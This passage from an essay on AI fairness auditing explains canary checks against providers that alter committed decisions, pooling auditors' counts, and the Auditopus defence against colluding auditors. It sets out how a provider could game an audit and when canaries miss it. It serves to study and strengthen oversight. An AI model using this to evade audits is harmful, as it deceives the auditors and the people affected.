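The protocol guarantees that the audited decisions are a random sample of the committed ones. By Godinot and colleagues' analysis, if the smaller group has 5,000 people in the audit set, then with 95% confidence the gap in the sample is within 4.2 percentage points of the gap in the whole list. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the committed decisions are the model's real ones. For this, the auditor relies on *canaries*, applications whose true decisions the auditor already knows, perhaps from the provider's public service. If the provider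 has altered $m$ of $n$ decisions, $k$ canaries reveal it with probability

$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\Bigr)^k ,$$

where $q$ is the chance that a canary passes for an ordinary application. The table shows the researchers' results for 50 canaries and a provider that wants to hide half of its approval gap.

| Data and groups | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
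|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is less certain than it looks. Godinot and colleagues present their main theorem as a minimum number of alterations, but the proof shows only that this number is enough to pass with a stated probability, so a provider might manage with fewer. The theorem's target was unreachable in all seven of their experimental settings, and the figures for the hidden audit set assume that the provider removed its whole gap, while those for the ordinary audit assume that it removed half. This difference explains why the share of altered answers doubles, and therefore why the detection rates are higher.

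Hiding the questions still helps, because it forces the provider to give answers that look fair across the whole list, not just on a few hundred cases. But most of the detection comes from the canaries, and even 50 of them detect very little when the minority group is small.

### Pooling several auditors' results

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases. Hospitals, employers and charities each hold some, but can't share them because they are confidential. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) let such organisations audit a language model together. Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares four counts: how many cases it tried from each group, and how many of those got a positive decision.

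The auditors must add up the counts and not average their separate results. Imagine two auditors who test the lender in different regions:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 0 points |
| Second auditor | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 0 points |
| Added together | 760 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 | 32 points |

Neither auditor sees a gap, but the combined figures show a large one because most of group B lives where the lender approves fewer people. This measure can show a gap even if the lender treats the two groups identically within each region and flipping the protected attribute never changes a decision.

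Some auditors in the pool may secretly be working for the provider, and nobody can check another auditor's counts without seeing its cases. Biswas and colleagues' system, Auditopus, therefore compares each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. Comparing auditors with each other would penalize honest auditors who have unusual clients. The audit runs in rounds, and each auditor makes the same number of queries in every round. An honest auditor draws at random from a fixed collection of cases, so its reports should stay similar. If a new report differs from the auditor's earlier ones by $S$ standard deviations, the others multiply it by $1/(1+S)^2$, so a difference of three standard deviations reduces its weight to a sixteenth.

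In tests with two language models and two datasets, this defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence, and by at least 62% compared with standard ways of discarding outliers. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Nearly fair models were the hardest to protect, because a small shift in the estimate can change the verdict.

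The system assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic. The second assumption requires the kind of concealment that Godinot and colleagues try to provide. Both protocols protect an estimate of average outcomes, which is what O'Neil wants to test, but neither produces a certificate.

### What auditors get to see

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Some developers of leading models had voluntarily allowed outside audits, but as far as the public knew, the auditors could only query the models and read limited documentation. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that black-box access at the developer's discretion was still common.

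Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. What the auditors can establish will depend on what the companies let them examine. Even an officially appointed auditor will face all the limits of black-box testing if they can only send prompts.

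Auditors can examine a model without taking a copy away, which weakens secrecy as a reason for refusing them deeper access. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run any analysis on the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. Where this is too restrictive, they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks.

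A lender with a small network could let an auditor run their own verifier on the lender's machine, which could be simpler than cryptography. The auditor would leave with one of three results: certified, refuted or undecided. The public would then have to trust the auditor, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof. Companies with the largest language models could offer the same access now, but no verifier can yet prove the lender's rule for a model of that size.
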